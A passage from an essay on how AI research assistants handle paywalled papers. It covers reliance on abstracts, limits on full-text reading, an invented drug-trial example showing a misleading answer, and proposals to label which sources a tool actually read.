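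Assistants differ widely in the languages of the sources they cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Chinese-language sources made up 24% of ChatGPT's citations, 46% of DeepSeek's and 94% of those from Baidu's Wenxin. These figures cover websites of all kinds, but if scholarly sources followed a similar pattern, users of different assistants would see different literatures.

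### Abstracts in place of papers

When a tool cannot open a paper, it usually falls back on the abstract, where authors have little room for qualifications.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of about 14,000 articles. The claims were stronger in the abstract than in the discussion in six of eight journals, and the exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals. MDPI publishes all eight journals, and no human checked the ratings, because Thelwall wanted to know how a model would interpret the text.

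Tests of whether full text improves answers have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compares how models perform with the full text of medical studies and with only the abstracts. Full text raised the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, one of the best models tested, by 4.8%. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts, one of them by 24.8%, probably because they could not handle such long documents. Models have since improved a great deal, so more should now benefit from full text.

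*Affinage* (2026), a system that summarises what is known about each gene, could retrieve only about 46% of the papers in full. On 76 genes, full text yielded 1,075 findings and abstracts 925. But when a second model compared the finished summaries, it rated the full-text version better 20 times and the abstract version better 24 times, with 33 ties. Since more than half of the papers were unavailable in full, the comparison may understate what complete access would add.

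Coverage can be much higher than that. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) reports full text for 81% of 412 papers, and PubMed Central supplied three quarters of those texts.

Partial access could also affect how a tool judges quality. According to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), models generally give health and life-science articles higher scores when given the full text than when given only the title and abstract. An assistant that reads open papers in full but only the abstracts of paywalled ones might rate the open ones higher for that reason alone.

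None of these tests used a dispute between two camps, so they don't show whether reading abstracts moves answers towards one side.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses two invented trials, a doctor asks an assistant whether a drug prevents strokes in people over 80. A paywalled trial enrolled 4,000 people aged 60 and over, and its abstract reports that the drug reduced strokes by a quarter. An open trial enrolled 900 people, all over 80, and found no clear benefit, though its authors write that it may have been too small to detect one.

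The assistant finds both trials but can open only the second. It answers that the drug probably works, because the larger trial found a benefit and the smaller one could have missed it.

A table in the paywalled trial would change this answer. Only 160 of its participants were over 80, with 80 in each group, and six people in each group had a stroke. The relative risk for this age group is

(6 / 80) / (6 / 80) = 1

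with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 3.0. The drug could prevent two thirds of strokes in people over 80 or triple them, so the large trial provides almost no direct evidence on the doctor's question. An assistant that had read the table would have relied mainly on the small trial and answered that the benefit was unproven.

Here the paywall helps the paywalled paper, because the assistant could read about the open trial's weaknesses but not the paywalled paper's. Free text generally helps a camp in training, but it can reduce the camp's influence in a search-based answer, because the assistant can also read the caveats. An open review that mentioned the 160 patients could have prevented the mistake if the search had ranked that passage highly enough.

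Even when a paper is open access, tools may read only part of it and could miss, for example, a table in the rest. In one experiment in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents could read at most 12,000 characters of a paper at a time, or about 41% of the typical paper's body.

### Disclosing what a tool could not read

Wingfield and Wingfield propose that developers of academic AI systems disclose when an answer rests solely on open-access sources, so that researchers know to search further. Developers could do this easily, and some already go further. Elicit, for example, labels each paper "Full text", "Abstract only" or "PDF link available". The last label usually means the publisher restricts automated downloads, so the user has to fetch the file.

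As worded, the Wingfields' rule would not help the doctor. The assistant used a paywalled abstract, so its answer did not rest solely on open sources and would carry no warning. Many other answers from tools that search paywalled abstracts would also carry no warning. In fields such as natural language processing, where nearly all papers are free, the warning would appear often but mean little.

Labels on individual sources would work better. If the large trial were marked "abstract only", the doctor would know which paper to check. A tool could also show why it failed to open each paper, since some failures can be fixed with a library login and others need a manual download. Al Kalbani and colleagues likewise advise researchers to review where and why a tool was blocked.

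Labels cannot cover papers that a tool never found. In the first round of the Spanish plume test, five tools together named only 57 of the 102 articles. Developers could partly address this by listing the indexes and publishers that each search covered, as researchers do in a systematic review, but the list would not show whether those sources included both sides of a dispute.

An answer may also draw on what the model learned in training, and access labels don't apply to that material. Asta marks a claim as "LLM memory" when it retrieved no passage to support it, and other tools could do the same.

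Disclosing that an answer depends on a paper the assistant has not read is most useful to people who can get the paper. A doctor with a hospital library can open the paywalled trial and find the table, but a student whose university does not subscribe would learn that the assistant had not read the paper and be unable to read it either.
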